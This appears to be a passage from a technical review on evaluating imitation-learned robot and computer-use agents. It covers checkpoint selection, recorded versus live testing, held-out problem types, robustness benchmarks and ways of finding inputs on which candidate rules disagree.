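Researchers have known for some years that validation loss is a poor way to choose among checkpoints. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study that introduced the robomimic benchmark, ran the checkpoints from each simulated training run 50 times each. They compared the best one with the one that had the lowest validation loss. The latter did between 10% and 100% worse, depending on the task and data. Taking the last checkpoint also gave losses within that range. (Cowling cites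 the range as 50% to 100%, but the original paper gives 10%.)

Some of this gap is luck. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score about 65% in 50 rollouts, so a typical checkpoint would look more than a fifth worse by chance alone. Luck can't explain a drop of 100%, where the chosen checkpoint never succeeded and another did. Most of these policies predicted a probability distribution over actions, so their loss, like a diffusion policy's, did not measure the error of the action the robot carried out.

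Action error may be a better guide within a single training run. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared 27 checkpoints on a simulated benchmark with 49 tasks. They calculated the ordinary squared error of the actions and a version that counts errors only at critical moments. When a robot moves a bottle, for example, the grip has to be precise, but how high the arm lifts the bottle matters little. An AI model marked the critical segments in each recording, such as grasping, inserting and fine alignment. The new measure also allows for small timing differences and applies the smoothing that the robot uses in operation.

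| What differed between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Ordinary error and success | Critical-moment error and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Amount of data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| All | 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 |

Ordinary error ranked five stages of training perfectly but ranked policies trained on different amounts of data almost backwards. Cowling found the usual relation between data and held-out error, so that relation differs between studies. Of all 27 checkpoints, the one with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, which had the lowest critical-moment error.

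Most of the improvement came from measuring error only at critical moments. This makes sense if only a few of a task's steps decide the outcome, as the single choice of arm does in the path-star task. Like other held-out measures, though, this method would probably miss a robot arm that never starts moving, because the critical moments it measures come later, when the arm reaches the object.

On real robots, Huang and colleagues found that the critical-moment error usually predicted success at least as well as the ordinary error when the same people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. When different people had recorded them, neither error was a reliable predictor. In one of those tests, unplugging a device in new surroundings, policies with higher error on either measure tended to perform better. A policy that has learned one person's style can have high error on another person's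 recordings and still succeed at the task. Each real-robot comparison involved only four levels of training data, so individual correlations could easily change.

### When held-out scores are too low

For agents that use computers, testing against recordings often underestimates success, because it rejects valid actions that the demonstrator didn't use. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer et al., 2025) cites an agent that succeeded 12% of the time against recordings and 36% of the time when its developers tested it on live websites.

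*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of several agents on 90 web tasks. In the recorded test, an agent saw a saved copy of each page and had to pick the action the demonstrator had taken. In the live test, it controlled a real browser while a person watched and judged whether it had completed the task. The paper's own agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks.

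| Agent | Recorded path, no wrong steps | Recorded path, at most one wrong step | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| SeeAct | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the buttons it described | 12 | 25 | 46 |

The 12% in the survey corresponds to SeeAct's score with one wrong step allowed. With no wrong steps allowed, it completed 3 of 90 tasks, or 3.3%, compared with 37.8% in the live test. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to valid plans that the recordings don't contain. An agent on a live site can also notice and correct a mistake, which isn't possible in a recorded test.

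Sager and colleagues describe the recorded task score as a lower bound on real success. This is reasonable for the strict score, because an agent that matches every recorded action should complete the task live if the website hasn't changed. But a score that allows a wrong step is no longer a lower bound. FLAN-T5-XL completed 22 tasks with one wrong step allowed but only 8 live, presumably because many of the allowed mistakes would prevent the agent from completing the task.

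The recorded scores also ranked the agents in the wrong order. FLAN-T5-XL, which was trained on demonstrations of this kind of task, chose the recorded action more often than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 completed four more tasks on live sites, a difference that could be chance. FLAN-T5-XL also beat SeeAct in both recorded tests, but SeeAct completed more than four times as many tasks live.

These models are old, but a later comparison also found that agents scored lower against recordings than in live tests. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on Chinese phone apps. Its largest model chose the recorded action in 84.1% of steps, and completed 47.4% of tasks when scored against the recording and 54.1% live. An earlier agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, went from 29.3% to 38.9%. Here the ranking of the agents stayed the same. Some of the rise may have come about because the live test left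 out 23 of the original 109 tasks and used another AI model as the judge.

Current benchmarks for computer-use agents mostly avoid the problem by running the agent and checking what it achieves. The widely used OSWorld checks the final state of the computer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checks intermediate goals, about nine per task, without requiring a particular sequence of clicks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on the OSWorld-Pro tasks and 83.4% on OSWorld. Checking each goal shows where a failed attempt went wrong, which an overall success rate does not.

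### Decisions that held-out error can support

Held-out action error is most useful for deciding when to stop training. In Cowling's runs, it levelled off for ACT after 20% to 40% of the planned training, but for Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations it was still falling at the end. Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot, so these runs can't confirm that success levels off at the same time. Huang and colleagues found a perfect ranking of training stages, which supports the idea, but they used only five checkpoints of one model.

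Held-out error can also reveal a broken training run or a faulty list of training examples, because the error stands out from that of similar runs. These checks take little compute and don't need a robot.

Cowling advises against using held-out error to choose between random seeds, kinds of policy or checkpoints that have already levelled off. It also shouldn't be used to choose which policies to test on a robot, since the policy with the lowest held-out error in this study was nearly useless on the robot. Error on the training demonstrations is even worse for comparing amounts of data, because policies trained on only 12 demonstrations had the lowest error on them and succeeded least often.

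For computer-use agents, Sager and colleagues recommend reporting step-level accuracy, which other researchers can reproduce, and live task success where possible. For robots, Cowling recommends reporting separate rates for how often the policy starts and how often it succeeds after starting. A user who sees 38% success would then know whether to work on the grasp or on the first second of movement.

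Cowling also proposes a quick test for the stuck arm. It would show the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, with the arm still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Cowling knew which situation to test from the robot rollouts, and nobody could have identified it from the average error.

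## Testing on problem types that were not demonstrated

Finding a failure like the stuck arm before deployment requires testing the agent on problems unlike the demonstrations. Test sets made in the usual way don't include such problems.

### Why a random split misses whole types

In a random split, the user shuffles the recorded examples, trains on most of them and keeps the rest for testing. If the user records 25 subtractions without borrowing and keeps five for testing, none of the test problems requires borrowing. The smaller-from-larger rule gets all five right, and it would also get all 500 right if the user had recorded 2,500 such problems and kept 500 for testing.

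Drawing test problems at random from the whole task is better, but a small set of test problems can still miss a type. If a type makes up a share $q$ of all problems, $n$ random problems include none of it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a type that makes up 10% of problems, ten random problems miss it 35% of the time. You need 29 problems for a 95% chance of including that type, and 299 for a type that makes up 1%.

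Even then, the user may mistake one failure in 29 for an occasional slip, unless someone notices that the failed problem was the only one that required borrowing. The user can instead use a *held-out type*, a class of problems that they keep entirely out of training and score separately.

### Five kinds of held-out type

A held-out type can differ from the demonstrations in several ways. The table gives a subtraction example of each.

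| What is new in the test | Demonstrations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of known steps | One borrow, in either the units or the tens | Borrows in both, as in 523 − 187 |
| Greater length | Three-digit numbers | Six-digit numbers |
| The starting situation | An empty answer line | A page with the units digit already filled in |
| A branch never taken | No borrowing | 652 − 238 |
| A pairing of features | Subtractions on white pages, additions on yellow ones | Subtractions on yellow pages |

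The missing branch is the hardest because the demonstrations don't show what to do there. An agent can get it right only if it already knows how to borrow or has written instructions. In the other four rows, every step the agent needs appears somewhere in the demonstrations. Failure on the yellow pages would have a different cause from failure on the other rows, since page colour shouldn't matter.

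An agent can do well on one kind of held-out type and fail almost completely on another. Weir, Yuan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language*, using a Minecraft-like grid world called DescribeWorld. After training on many other tasks, their agent watches one demonstration of a new task and then has to do the same task on a different map. The results below are for a version that describes the demonstration in words and then follows its own description.

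| Split | Training tasks | Test tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70% of tasks | The other 30% | 65.1% |
| New combination | Iron shrines, wood flooring | Iron flooring | 1.3% |
| New use | A diamond house by itself | A diamond house on a field | 5.1% |
| New role | Water as terrain to cross or avoid | Building on water | 4.6% |
| Greater length | The shorter 90% of tasks | The longest 10% | 62.6% |

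The agent usually learned a new task from one demonstration on the random split, and it coped with longer tasks, but it hardly ever succeeded when familiar parts appeared in a new arrangement. The random split alone would therefore overstate its ability to learn new tasks. Weir and colleagues also found that, for tasks that involved building on water, about half of the agent's wrong descriptions were wrong only about the place, with "field" instead of "water", for example. The agent had replaced the unfamiliar case with a familiar one, much as a pupil swaps two digits to avoid borrowing in subtraction. It was a small model trained for this one world, so a current language model would probably not make that particular mistake.

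### Robots in changed scenes

Robotics researchers long tested imitation learning in the same setting where they had recorded the demonstrations. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), Toyer, Shah and colleagues tested it in changed settings. They designed eight tasks in a simple two-dimensional world, such as pushing blocks into a line or sorting them by colour. For each task, they trained agents on ten demonstrations that all began from the same arrangement, then tested them with one aspect of the scene changed at a time.

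The table compares behaviour cloning with GAIL, which trains a policy against a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. A score of 0 corresponds to doing nothing and 1 to a perfect demonstrator.

| Change from the demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Everything shifted slightly | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| New shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
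| New colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| New layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |

GAIL did better in the demonstrated arrangement but worse when the colours changed, so the better method depends on what will vary in use. This ranking is tentative because scores differed a lot between tasks. Both methods nearly failed on new layouts. On some tasks, Toyer and colleagues saw the agent make the same movement wherever the objects were, so it had learned a motion that worked for only one arrangement.

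Current robot policies do much better, but their average scores still don't show which problem types they handle poorly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a widely used test, alters the tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. *DIVA* (2026) describes it as having 10,030 variants in seven groups. Under the standard rules, a policy trains only on the original LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each variant once.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on the original tasks and 80.03% on the variants. The table shows its results alongside those of another recent policy, from *ΔWAM* (2026), for six of the seven groups.

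| What changed | Variants | ABot-M0 | *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 83.9% | 91.2% |
| Background | 1,076 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 94.9% | 86.8% |

ABot-M0 looks nearly perfect on the original tasks but fails two times in five when the arm starts in a new position. The other policy handles new starting positions well and has most trouble with new layouts. A single total would not help a user choose between them. The second policy's total is also doubtful. The paper reports 87.8%, but with the mix of variants that *DIVA* lists, the policy's rates on the other groups would give at most 83.4%, even if it scored perfectly on sensor noise. The two figures may be based on different mixes.

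A policy can have a fairly good overall score and still fail almost every time on one problem type. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on the whole benchmark but succeeded on only 9.8% of the variants with a changed camera.

Testing on changed scenes can also reverse the ranking of policies. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces the failure that occurs when the usual pairing of task and viewpoint breaks, and compares its own policy, DILL, with several others. On the original tasks, an earlier policy, UniVLA, succeeded 95.5% of the time and DILL 81.6%. Averaged over changes of camera, lighting, background and noise, UniVLA fell to 43.3% and DILL only to 69.1%.

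This comparison favours DILL somewhat, because Kim and colleagues had trained it on other robot recordings that they altered to vary the viewpoint and background, so a moved camera was less new to it. The same difficulty affects any test of a pretrained model, because a problem type is fully held out only if it is absent from all of the model's training, and most users can't check that.

Only some of these results are evidence of edge-case overfitting. A policy that fails on new positions may have learned only a sub-case of the task. Failure under new lighting instead suggests that the policy relies on a shortcut or that its vision is not robust.

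### New maps and longer routes

A model can generalise almost perfectly to one kind of new problem and poorly to another. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained a small transformer to find shortest paths on a grid with some connections blocked. The model received a start and an end and had to write the route as a series of compass directions. Any shortest route counted as correct.

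The model succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps left out of its shortest-path training, as long as the routes were no longer than those in training. Its pretraining data had included random walks on those maps, which provided information about which points were connected. On longer routes, success fell to 77.4% at 21–30 steps and 53.0% at 31–40.

To see how much of this decline came from longer routes having more chances for error, the team split each long route into two parts of a length the model had trained on and tested each part separately.

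| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route right | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts right when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route right, among those with both parts right | 81.1% | 58.9% |

In the longer group, the model could solve both parts of a route but not the whole route in about 33% of cases (79.6% × 41.1%). These cases make up about 70% of its failures in this group, and the share is similar in the shorter group. Most of the decline therefore comes from the length of the route, not from hard sections within it. However, the decline is gradual, so long routes aren't a problem type on which the model always fails.

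Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse. Reinforcement learning never exceeded the best result from ordinary training on examples. Sampling ten answers and choosing the shortest raised success at every length, but success still fell as routes got longer.

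In the same study, the model reached 94% on new maps when each example used a different pair of endpoints, and 82% when the same small number of examples covered fewer pairs with 32 solutions each. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small test on mathematics problems, where examples that covered more combinations of operations helped most. These results suggest that a user who can give twenty demonstrations would do better to solve twenty different problems than to solve fewer problems in several ways each.

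### Leaving out one combination at a time

The score on a held-out type also depends heavily on which type the tester chooses. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, measured this with chains of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The seven operations work on the numbers' binary digits and form 49 ordered pairs. The model received an example of a chain without the names of the operations, and had to work out which two they were and apply them to a new number. For instance, XOR followed by OR turns 5, 3 and 18 into 22, and no other pair in the set does.

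Gray trained a model on 48 of the 49 pairs, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for every pair. The model got 88–94% of the seen chains right. On the missing pair, its accuracy, averaged over three training runs, ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, with a mean of 41.8% across all pairs.

The worst case would barely lower the score on an ordinary random test. If all 49 pairs are equally common and the model gets 91% of problems right on 48 of them and 9.2% on the last, its overall score is 89.3%.

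The training data contained enough information to solve the held-out pairs. A program that worked out each operation from the seen chains and then tried every pair scored at least 99.2% on the seven held-out pairs for which Gray lists its results. The failures therefore came from how the network learned. The network did worst on pairs of closely related operations, such as OR followed by AND (12.3%).

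When the model had to name the operations without writing the intermediate values, its score on XOR followed by OR fell from 73.2% to 29.1%, and its scores on the other three pairs tested this way also fell. This is some evidence that demonstrations that show intermediate work help an agent handle combinations it hasn't seen.

Gray's design suggests a way to test generalisation without withholding a known type from the final agent, which a user with few demonstrations won't want to do. The user can train several trial agents, each without one type, and then train the final agent on everything. The trial scores give only a rough idea of how the final agent would handle a type that nobody thought of, because that type may be harder than the known ones, and Gray's results vary widely even among pairs of the same seven operations. For a skill file written by a language model, each trial takes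 only a few minutes of computing.

### When training on the test set makes no difference

Normally, a model that trains on the test problems themselves should have a large advantage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, turned this into a check on the test. They define the *Oracle Performance Gap* as

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

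where both scores are on the test set, $P_{\text{train}}$ for a model trained on the ordinary training set and $P_{\text{test}}$ for one trained on the test set. They compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
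|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 68.8% | 42.0% | 64.2% | 34.6% |

The gap for reinforcement learning was also close to zero on three other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping training and test problems separate no longer shows whether such a model generalises, because it gains no advantage from having seen the test problems.

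A random split does seem to be a weak test, but the gap is less direct evidence of this than it appears. Reinforcement learning on the test problems raised the score only to 74%, so the model had evidently not memorised the answers. A method that learns little from the particular problems it sees would have a gap near zero on any test. Fine-tuning is also a flawed comparison, because it left the model worse than before training.

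In more useful experiments, they trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and tested all five on every level. The average scores were almost identical, from 78.6% to 80.1%. At the hardest level, though, the model trained on that level beat the average of the others by 9.1 points, compared with 2.6 at the easiest. Some of this advantage may come from memorization, because the test on each model's own level used the data it had trained on.

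In another experiment, they trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five groups of 80 problems, each group less similar to the training problems than the last. Training improved the 7-billion-parameter model by 7.25 points on the nearest group and made it 2.5 points worse on the furthest. That drop is about two problems, but the gain shrank steadily across the five groups, and a smaller model showed the same pattern.

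### Hand-written tests for rare situations

A tester can write the missing situations by hand instead of withholding data. Knott and colleagues borrowed this idea from *unit tests* in software, which check a program on specific inputs with known answers. Each of their agents works with a partner in Overcooked.

They first listed three kinds of unusual situations: odd states of the kitchen, odd behaviour by the partner, and behaviour that the agent can recognise only by remembering what happened before. They then turned each situation into a concrete scene where anyone could see what the agent should do.

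| Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A finished soup stands on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The agent holds an object that nobody needs | Put it down |
| The agent stands in the partner's way | Move |
| The partner stops playing | Take over the partner's work |

They dropped any scene where the right response was debatable. They made several versions of each remaining scene with small differences, such as where objects lay, because a learned agent may pass one version and fail another. Finally, they watched trained agents play, and played with them in odd ways, to get ideas for more tests.

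None of the trained agents scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, since a planning program that the researchers designed by hand scored between 75% and 95% on the three kinds of test. Agents did better on the tests when their practice games started from varied situations taken from human play, but their average reward stayed the same or fell, so anyone who looked only at reward would have rejected this change to training.

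The method applies easily to office work. A user who has taught an agent to file expenses could write tests with a foreign receipt, an amount above the approval limit, a half-completed form, and a duplicate claim. Each test needs a sentence saying what the agent should do, and writing it often reveals a decision that the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Safe behaviour on new tasks

An agent may learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitate a teacher who ignores safety. On both training tasks and new ones, it measures *imitation error*, the distance between the agent's action and the teacher's in the same situation.

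In one experiment, a network flew a simulated quadcopter to various targets. In another, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 imitated GPT-5.2 on customer database tasks. The safe teacher in the second experiment followed rules such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. Errors can be compared only within each experiment.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
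|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer database | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On the customer database's training tasks, the two teachers were about equally easy to imitate. On new tasks, the error of the agent with the unsafe teacher hardly changed, while the other agent's error rose by more than half.

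Slutzky and colleagues argue that this isn't just a weakness of current training. Safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. A quadcopter that ignores forbidden regions can fly straight towards any target, but one that avoids them may need quite different routes to two neighbouring targets. To make this precise, they use the *Lipschitz constant* of the mapping $K$ from a task $Q$ to the best way of controlling the system:

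$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2) \rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert}.$$

The constant is the most that the best controller can change for a given change in the task. When it is large, knowing the right behaviour on one task is less helpful for predicting the right behaviour on a similar one. For a class of simple linear systems, they proved that the constant with a safety requirement is at least a certain multiple of the constant without it, and that this multiple can be arbitrarily large. For some systems the multiple is below 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safety requirement makes the constant larger, but in their simulations it consistently did.

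The argument would apply to any behaviour with more exceptions, whether or not they concern safety. The experiments also don't count how often an agent broke a rule. Like the other step-by-step measures, imitation error can't distinguish harmless differences in wording from a missing warning. The language model was very small by current standards.

An agent's success on new tasks does not show that it will follow a safety rule in them. The rule needs a separate test in each kind of task. A user who demonstrated asking before deleting emails should also test whether the agent asks before deleting files, calendar entries and contacts.

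### How many tests each type needs

Suppose an agent passes all $n$ tests of one type. If its true failure rate on that type were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
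| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | Above 1.0% |

For more than about 30 tests, $3/n$ is a good approximation. The tests have to be different problems drawn at random from the problem type. Running one problem ten times shows only how consistent the agent is on that problem.

Ten perfect results are thus weak evidence that an agent is reliable, but ten tests of a type are more than enough to detect edge-case overfitting, where the agent fails all or nearly all problems of that type. An agent that fails 90% of a type has a one in a thousand chance of passing three tests. With 60 tests, a user could try three problems from each of 20 types and would almost certainly detect any type the agent had failed to learn. If the 60 problems were instead chosen at random, there would be a 55% chance that none came from a type that makes up 1% of the task. It makes sense to start with a few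 tests of every type, then add many more for types where even an occasional failure would be costly, such as payments.

The results should include both the average score and the score on the worst problem type, with the number of tests for each. The average estimates how often the agent will succeed if the mix of problems stays the same, but someone who works mostly on the worst type can expect a success rate closer to the score for that type.

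However, a low worst score can be bad luck. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten types, and each type gets ten tests, there is a 72% chance that at least one type scores 6 out of 10 or lower. Testing the worst type again on new problems before drawing a conclusion reduces the risk of being misled. Good results also need a correction for the number of types. If an agent passes 30 out of 30 tests on each of ten types, the user can be 95% confident that every failure rate is below 16%. For a single type, the bound would be 9.5%.

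### Types that nobody listed

One objection is that a user can hold out or write tests only for problem types they have thought of, so the dangerous types, which they haven't thought of, go untested. Knott and colleagues accept this and write that a test suite "will never be final" and that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust.

A user can estimate how much the list leaves out by sorting 100 random cases from past work into the listed types, without solving them or running the agent. If every case fits, the same formula gives 95% confidence that unlisted types make up less than 3% of such work. Any case that doesn't fit is a new type to add. The estimate only applies to work like that in the records, and the sample will probably miss a rare type, even one where a single failure would be a disaster.

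To find problem types that were not demonstrated, it helps to go through the procedure and ask at each step what would make a person act differently. In column subtraction, the answers are few enough to list completely. Cai and colleagues could cover every local situation in addition because they knew what input their network received at each step. The situations in office tasks can't all be listed, but the question still brings up cases that a user would not record by chance. Programs can also generate candidate tests automatically.

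The list also has to keep growing because once a user adds demonstrations of a type that failed, it no longer tests how the agent handles something new. After Tong and colleagues added routes of 32 and 34 steps, for example, success at 30 steps showed that the repair had worked, but testing whether the agent could handle longer routes than it had been shown would then have required routes of more than 34 steps.

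## Finding test problems on which the possible rules disagree

A user can also look for a missing problem type without listing types first. The method is to collect several rules that fit the demonstrations, search for a *distinguishing input* (one on which the rules give different answers), and ask the user which answer is right.

Suppose the candidates are the school procedure and the smaller-from-larger rule, which both fit the 20 easy subtractions. Both give 35 for 58 − 23, so that problem doesn't distinguish them. For 52 − 27, the school procedure gives 25 and smaller-from-larger gives 35. The user has to know the answer to 52 − 27, but doesn't have to think of borrowing as a type of problem.

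### Choosing the question

With more than two candidates, some questions eliminate more of them than others. The table uses the four subtraction rules from earlier.

| Question | School procedure | Smaller from larger | Write 0 where the top digit is smaller | Turn a 0 into a 9 without borrowing further | Most rules an answer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
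| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 2 |
| 403 − 128 | 275 | 325 | 300 | 375 | 1 |

A common strategy is to choose the question with the best worst case. If $H$ is the set of remaining rules and $H_{x,y}$ contains those that answer $y$ on input $x$, the best input has the highest value of

$$1 - \max_y \frac{|H_{x,y}|}{|H|}.$$

This is the share of rules that the least helpful answer still eliminates. It is 0 for 58 − 23, one half for 52 − 27 and three quarters for 403 − 128, so the user's answer to 403 − 128 is enough to identify the rule. If none of the rules produces the user's answer, either the user made a slip or the intended rule isn't among the candidates.

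*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that programming-by-example systems search for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. They can run the candidates on a fixed pool of inputs and compare the outputs, or they can write "these two programs give different outputs" as a logical formula and have a solver find an input that satisfies it. For the school procedure and smaller-from-larger, the formula reduces to "some top digit is smaller than the digit below it", which describes every problem that needs borrowing. Solvers work well for numbers and short strings, but constructing a photograph or a complex document that meets a logical condition is much harder.

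### Programs that contain neural networks

Eliminating every program whose output differs from the user's answer is risky if part of the program is a neural network. Suppose a user wants to crop everyone holding a baseball bat out of a set of photos. If the object detector misses a bat, the correct program gives the wrong output on that photo, and the system eliminates the program.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a tool called SmartLabel. (*Active learning* means the learner chooses which examples to ask about.) SmartLabel replaces each of the network's predictions with a set of labels that very probably includes the true one. For example, a program might count the handwritten digits above 5 in a list of four. If the network's sets are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}, the count is 2 or 3, depending on the second digit.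 SmartLabel keeps the program if the user answers 2 or 3.

This keeps the correct program but also many wrong ones, so SmartLabel needs more information from the user. It can ask for the right output on a new input, or ask about a single label, such as whether the second digit is a 0 or an 8. It chooses between these questions by comparing their worst cases.

The team tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with pictures of digits. Each task began with two examples, which left about 1,500 candidate programs on average, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. SmartLabel found the intended program in 98.4% of runs. Two earlier methods, SampleSy and LearnSy, which treat the network's predictions as correct, found it in 65.0% and 58.0%.

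SmartLabel needed 4.9 questions on average, compared with 93.9 when it chose questions at random. It needed 7.9 when it used the network's confidence to choose the question with the best expected result, partly because the network sometimes assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

"Found" here means that the program agreed with the intended one on a fixed pool of inputs. When *Choose, Don't Label* required identical behaviour on every possible input, SmartLabel's success rate was 84.9% on image editing, compared with 95.7% in SmartLabel's own evaluation, and 86.4% on image search, compared with 99.2%. A pool of inputs can omit the case that separates two rules, just as a set of demonstrations can. If no subtraction in the pool requires borrowing, the search ends with smaller-from-larger still among the candidates.

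### Multiple-choice questions about a whole type

Socrates, the tool introduced in *Choose, Don't Label*, doesn't need a pool, because its questions describe a kind of input instead of showing one. Suppose Alice blurs every face but her own in one photo. The same edit fits programs that blur everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, or everyone except the leftmost person. Socrates handles this in five steps:

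1. For each pair of candidate programs, it works out conditions under which their outputs must differ.
2. It combines these into one short description that separates as many pairs as possible. Here, the description is of a photo with Alice, a smiling person on the far left who isn't blonde, and a blonde person who isn't smiling.
3. It groups the programs by what they would do with that photo and merges the groups into at most four of similar size.
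4. It finds a short condition that distinguishes each group, and a language model turns these conditions into answer options, such as "only Alice stays unblurred".
5. It removes the programs that conflict with the user's choice, and repeats the process until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

For subtraction, the question to the user might be, "When the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, should the agent borrow, swap the digits, or write 0?" Because the question describes the type of problem missing from the demonstrations, the user also learns what to demonstrate next.

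Socrates found the intended program in all 157 test tasks, usually after four to six questions, using simulated answers that were always correct. SampleSy and LearnSy solved 77.5% and 76.2% of the tasks with tables and structured data, and SmartLabel solved 85.5% of the image tasks. Because the candidates always included the intended program, these results show how well Socrates chooses among candidates, but they don't show how often a real system's candidates would include the right program.

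Real users also make mistakes. In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of questions that asked them to write the right output for a given input. Average times were similar, at 48 and 56 seconds. One wrong answer can eliminate the intended program. If errors were independent, a user would answer four multiple-choice questions in a row correctly 61% of the time, and four output-writing questions 17% of the time. The perfect score with simulated users would probably fall a lot with real ones.

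### Comparing several trained copies

To find alternative rules for a neural policy, a user can train several copies on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. The user then runs all the copies on many new problems, which need no answers yet, and looks for those on which the copies disagree most. Machine-learning researchers call this *query by committee*.

For tasks with a single right answer, disagreement can be the fraction of pairs in which the two copies give different answers. If five copies compute 52 − 27, and three answer 35 while two answer 25, six of the ten pairs differ, so the disagreement is 0.6. For a robot, disagreement can be the average distance between the movements that the copies predict in the same situation.

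Two copies can act differently while following the same rule. They might save a file in different ways, or go around an obstacle on opposite sides. Comparing final results avoids most of these false alarms. But once two copies have acted differently, they face different situations, so giving every copy the same history shows more precisely where their decisions diverge. People also use agreement between models to estimate accuracy, but here it is only needed to choose which problems to check.

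The weakness of this method is that copies with the same preference will agree on the wrong rule. Suppose each copy independently learns smaller-from-larger with probability $p$ and the school procedure otherwise. The chance that $K$ copies include both rules is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With five copies, the chance that at least two disagree is 94% if $p = 0.5$, 41% if $p = 0.9$ and only 5% if $p = 0.99$. More copies help unless $p$ is 1, in which case no number of them will reveal the problem.

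In Cowling's robot experiments, SmolVLA policies that differed only in their random seed varied widely in how often they started moving, so comparing them would have exposed the stuck arm. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy almost never started, so its copies would mostly have stayed still too, and comparing them would have shown little disagreement.

Copies that differ in more than their random seed are less likely to share a bias towards the same rule. A user could vary the type of network or the pretrained model, or change the training loss so that it rewards disagreement on new inputs while every copy still fits the demonstrations. For a written skill, the user could have different language models each write a version from the same recording, but models with similar training may still omit the same step.

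### When one language model proposes every candidate

Shared preferences are also a problem when a single language model writes all the candidates. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) has the model write many Python programs that fit the examples, then weights each program based on the probability the model assigns it. The method requests the correct output for the input expected to reduce uncertainty most, removes the programs that got it wrong, and stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half the total weight.

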